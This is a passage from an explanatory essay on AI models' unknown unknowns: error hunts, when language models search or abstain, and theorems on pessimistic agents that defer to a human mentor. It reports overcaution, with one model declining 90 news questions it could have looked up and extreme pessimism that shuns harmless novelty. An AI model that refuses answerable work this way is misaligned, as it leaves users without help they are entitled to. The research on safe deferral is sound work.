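Lakkaraju and colleagues state two conditions for success: the confident errors must cluster, and the available features must be able to describe the clusters. Without suitable features, no algorithm can do better than a blind search. Abstention training needs similar conditions to reach a confident error, but here the classifier itself doesn't have to use the features. A developer who finds that the classifier fails on brown dogs can block its answers for that group.

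Later projects have mixed the two approaches. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* derives simple rules that approximate a model's confident predictions, then challenges workers to come up with examples that contradict them. Google similarly invited the public to find photographs that image classifiers would confidently get wrong, according to Android Police's *machine learning faces its toughest challenge yet discerning doughnuts from bagels* (2021).

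Such hunts are harder to run on a language model. Almost anyone can recognize a white dog, but checking an obscure date takes research, and no one can flag an error that everyone shares. The hunters also choose their examples deliberately, so we can't apply the Good-Turing method to their finds to estimate how many errors remain.

### Looking everything up

Yona and colleagues argue that a model that can search the web still needs a sense of its own uncertainty to decide when to search and how much to trust the results. They say that tools solve a storage problem, because the model no longer has to hold every fact, but create a control problem, because it now has to make these decisions. A test that scores only final answers can hide poor decisions about searching and trust, since a model may do well because the search engine is good.

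A model could instead search every time. The model in the earlier example gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, answers 200 wrongly in ways that vary between attempts, and gives the same wrong answer on every attempt at each of the other 100. Suppose a search returns the right answer 90% of the time, whatever the question, and the model always accepts the result.

| Policy | Searches | Right | Wrong |
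|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0 | 700 | 300 |
| Search when answers vary | 200 | 880 | 120 |
| Always search | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |

If the model searches only when in doubt, all 100 of its confident errors remain. Always searching corrects 90 of them but replaces 70 right answers with wrong ones, so the 800 extra searches add only 20 right answers. The model's confident answers are right 87.5% of the time, so if searches were right less often than that, the extra ones would reduce the number of right answers.

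The model could make better use of those searches by treating any conflict with a confident answer as a reason for doubt. Of its 800 confident answers, 630 would be right and match the search results, at least 160 would conflict with them, and at most 10 would be wrong without any conflict. Nearly all the confident errors would therefore become known unknowns.

This is an advantage over relying on self-knowledge, and Yona and colleagues' argument doesn't remove it. But the calculation assumes that errors in the search results are independent of the model's errors. Models learn from much of the same text that search engines index, so a false date that appears on many websites may well appear in both the search results and the model's answer.

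### How well models decide when to search

Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers*, tested five commercial models on two sets of 200 questions. One set covered news from two days in November 2025, which they believed was after the models' training ended, and the other had widely known answers. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched selectively, on at least 90% of the news questions and only 1% of the others.

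But about 58% of the news questions contained a clue that they were about news, such as a year or the word "recent", compared with one of the 200 familiar questions. The researchers' main score for the news questions runs from −1 to 1 and rewards searching and then answering correctly. Those two models scored 0.83 to 0.85 on questions with such a clue and 0.57 to 0.58 on the rest. The familiar questions were also very easy. Every model got at least 98.5% of them right without searching, so the test provides little evidence about confident errors.

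Mistral Small had the opposite problem. It searched on only 39 of 191 news questions, though it answered 38 of those correctly. It abstained on 90 of the others, even though it could have looked up the answers. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) uses the term "knowing-doing gap" for the general problem of recognizing that a tool is needed but not using it. The prompt may be partly responsible, because it told Mistral Small to search only for current information or obscure facts it did not know. Because of a flaw in the test software, GPT-5 mini never received that instruction.

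Other experiments do find that models overuse tools. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that leading models called a tool 19.8% of the time on average when every available tool was irrelevant to the request. The error rate for open models reached 37.5%.

### What searching costs and misses

In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, and let them search Wikipedia freely, up to ten times per question. They measured usage in tokens, counting each search as 500 tokens and each token the model read as a quarter of a token.

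| Average of nine models | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions answered correctly | 55.5% | 68.8% |
| Unanswerable questions declined | 54.7% | 47.7% |
| Cost per correct response, in tokens | 382 | 765 |

Searching doubled the cost of a correct response and made models worse at declining unanswerable questions. The second effect is smaller than it looks because much of it comes from Hermes 3, a model with only 3 billion parameters, whose rate of declining these questions fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight models' scores fell by an average of about 2.5 percentage points.

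The first search made OpenAI's o4-mini much more accurate, but further searches helped less, and the benefit levelled off after about seven. Its ability to decline unanswerable questions kept getting worse as it searched more. A version built for long research tasks used about 38,900 tokens per correct response, over 221 times as many as GPT-4o-mini without search.

The models did worst on questions that lacked a necessary detail, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?" They declined 27.7% of these without search and 22.0% with it. A search can't show whether the user means the country or the American state, so the model has to ask. Searching helps more when the results reveal the problem. Xie and colleagues found that models abstained more often when the retrieved text contained evidence against answering, and a search that returns nothing may similarly keep a model from answering questions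 about the invented terms in PhantomBench.

Checking every answer also fails when nobody thinks of the right thing to check. The economist who planned his driveway without considering city regulations could have looked up the price of every paving stone without learning that he needed permission. A broad search might have turned up the rule by accident, but a policy of checking every answer wouldn't guarantee that.

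### Acting on the worst plausible model

Instead of looking for its gaps, a system could act so cautiously that they rarely matter. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealized agent that does this. It starts with a collection of world-models, each of which predicts the observations and rewards that follow from its actions, and gives each one a probability. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as it learns. At each step it takes the most probable models until their total exceeds a chosen level β, and follows the plan with the best worst case among them:

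choose the plan π that maximizes the minimum of V(π, ν) over those models

where V(π, ν) is the average future reward of plan π if model ν is true.

Suppose such an agent controls the temperature in the botanist's greenhouse. It assigns 90% probability to a model in which the seeds do best at 10°C, 8% to one in which anything above 9°C kills them, and 2% to others. A setting of 10°C earns a reward of 1 under the first model and 0 under the second. A setting of 5°C earns 0.8 under both. An agent that averaged over its models would choose 10°C, because the average reward is at least 0.9. If β is 95%, the pessimistic agent considers both main models and stays at 5°C. If β is 85%, it considers only the first and chooses 10°C.

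An agent this cautious would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, such as a human operator, who can choose actions for it. The agent is more likely to defer when the mentor could plausibly do much better than the agent's worst case, and it always defers when its worst-case reward is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent gets at least as much reward as the mentor would, while the probability that it defers falls to zero.

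Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. Let E be any such event, for example the collapse of the greenhouse roof. Over the agent's whole lifetime, the probability that it never causes E for the first time, except when the mentor chooses the action, is at least

1 − (1 − β) / w

where w is the probability that the agent initially gave to a particular "trap" model. This model matches the true world exactly until E happens, after which all rewards are zero forever.

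The proof uses the two-worlds argument. Until E happens, the true world and the trap produce the same data, so no evidence can lower the trap's probability relative to the truth. A learner that has to answer questions correctly therefore can't tell the two apart. The same fact helps the pessimist, because with β high enough the trap always stays among the models it considers. Causing E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or defers, even if nobody has described E or thought of it.

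### Where the original problem returns

The theorem assumes that the agent's models include the true world and the traps. Cohen and Hutter can satisfy this by including every world that a computer program could simulate, which makes the assumption fairly harmless, but no real machine could do the calculations. A practical version would have to use a much smaller collection of models. If neither the truth nor the trap is in it, the agent has the same trouble as the botanist whose rules had no upper temperature limit.

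Choosing β is a less obvious difficulty. If the trap model for E starts with a probability of one in a million, keeping the risk below 1% requires a β of at least 99.999999%. Designers no longer have to describe the danger, but they still have to guess how improbable its trap model might be. For an event that nobody has thought of, they don't know that probability, so they can't tell whether their β is high enough.

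Setting β extremely high for safety makes the agent avoid harmless and beneficial novelties as well as dangerous ones. Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 experiment by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. They show that their agent can still improve on its mentor in a simple case. If heads earns 1, tails earns ½ and the mentor tosses a fair coin, the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. They argue only informally that it would do much better than a human in a complicated world.

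### Asking for help when a situation is unfamiliar

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), an agent faces a series of situations and, without reasoning over whole worlds, either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Every action carries some chance of irreparable harm. The agent's overall chance of avoiding disaster is the product of its chances at each step, so even small risks are serious. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each of 1,000 steps has only a 37% chance of getting through them all.

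An impossibility result shows that, in the worst case, an agent that asks a mentor about a shrinking share of situations is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor would always have avoided one. This can happen when the possible situations fall into many small regions and the safe action in one region gives no clue to the safe action in another. An agent that seldom asks will never have asked about most regions, so it has to guess there.

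The result changes if the mentor follows a rule from a known class that is simple enough to learn. The agent then does two things:

1. It learns the mentor's rule by a standard method, asking for help at random from time to time.
2. Before acting, it looks for the most similar situation in which the mentor took the action it is about to take. If even that one is too different, it asks.

Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's extra risk of disaster, compared with the mentor's, then approaches zero over a long enough series, and so does the share of situations in which it asks. This requires a further assumption, which they call local generalization. If x is the current situation and x′ is an earlier one, then

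|safety of the right action for x − safety of using the action for x′| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

where L is a fixed number. In other words, what the mentor did in a similar situation must be nearly as safe in this one.

Asking for help when a new case is too far from past ones would help the botanist. If a mentor has told her to sow at 5°C and she is about to sow at 10°C, the nearest precedent is five degrees away, so she asks. This works even though none of the rules she is considering has an upper limit, because she measures distance from past cases instead of comparing explanations. The formal guarantee no longer applies if the mentor's rule is outside the class of rules she considers, but asking still prevents this error.

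Measuring distance raises the same problem. Plaut and colleagues point out that the agent doesn't need to know how the situations are represented, and that a detector of unfamiliar inputs could supply the distances. Such detectors can fail badly, as the image models did with house numbers. A question about Einstein's second Nobel Prize is also worded much like a question about his first, but it needs a different reply. For local generalization to hold there, the measure of distance would have to place the two questions far apart, so it would have to reflect the same difference that the model failed to detect.

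An agent may also need to ask for help often. For a series of T situations, each described by n numbers, the bound on requests grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Leaving out constants and slower-growing factors, the bound for a million situations is about 100,000 requests if one number describes each situation. With 100 numbers, it is about 966,000, which would allow the agent to ask almost every time. A language model's inputs take far more than 100 numbers to describe, though real situations may be more orderly than the worst case.

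Both guarantees also depend on the mentor. Cohen and Hutter's agent may still cause a disaster when it defers to a mentor who doesn't see the danger. Plaut and colleagues measure their agent's risk against the mentor's, so an AI doctor in 1970 could have matched its supervisor perfectly and still blamed stress for most stomach ulcers. For high-stakes uses, they recommend a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest that it may be better not to use the system if no such mentor is available.
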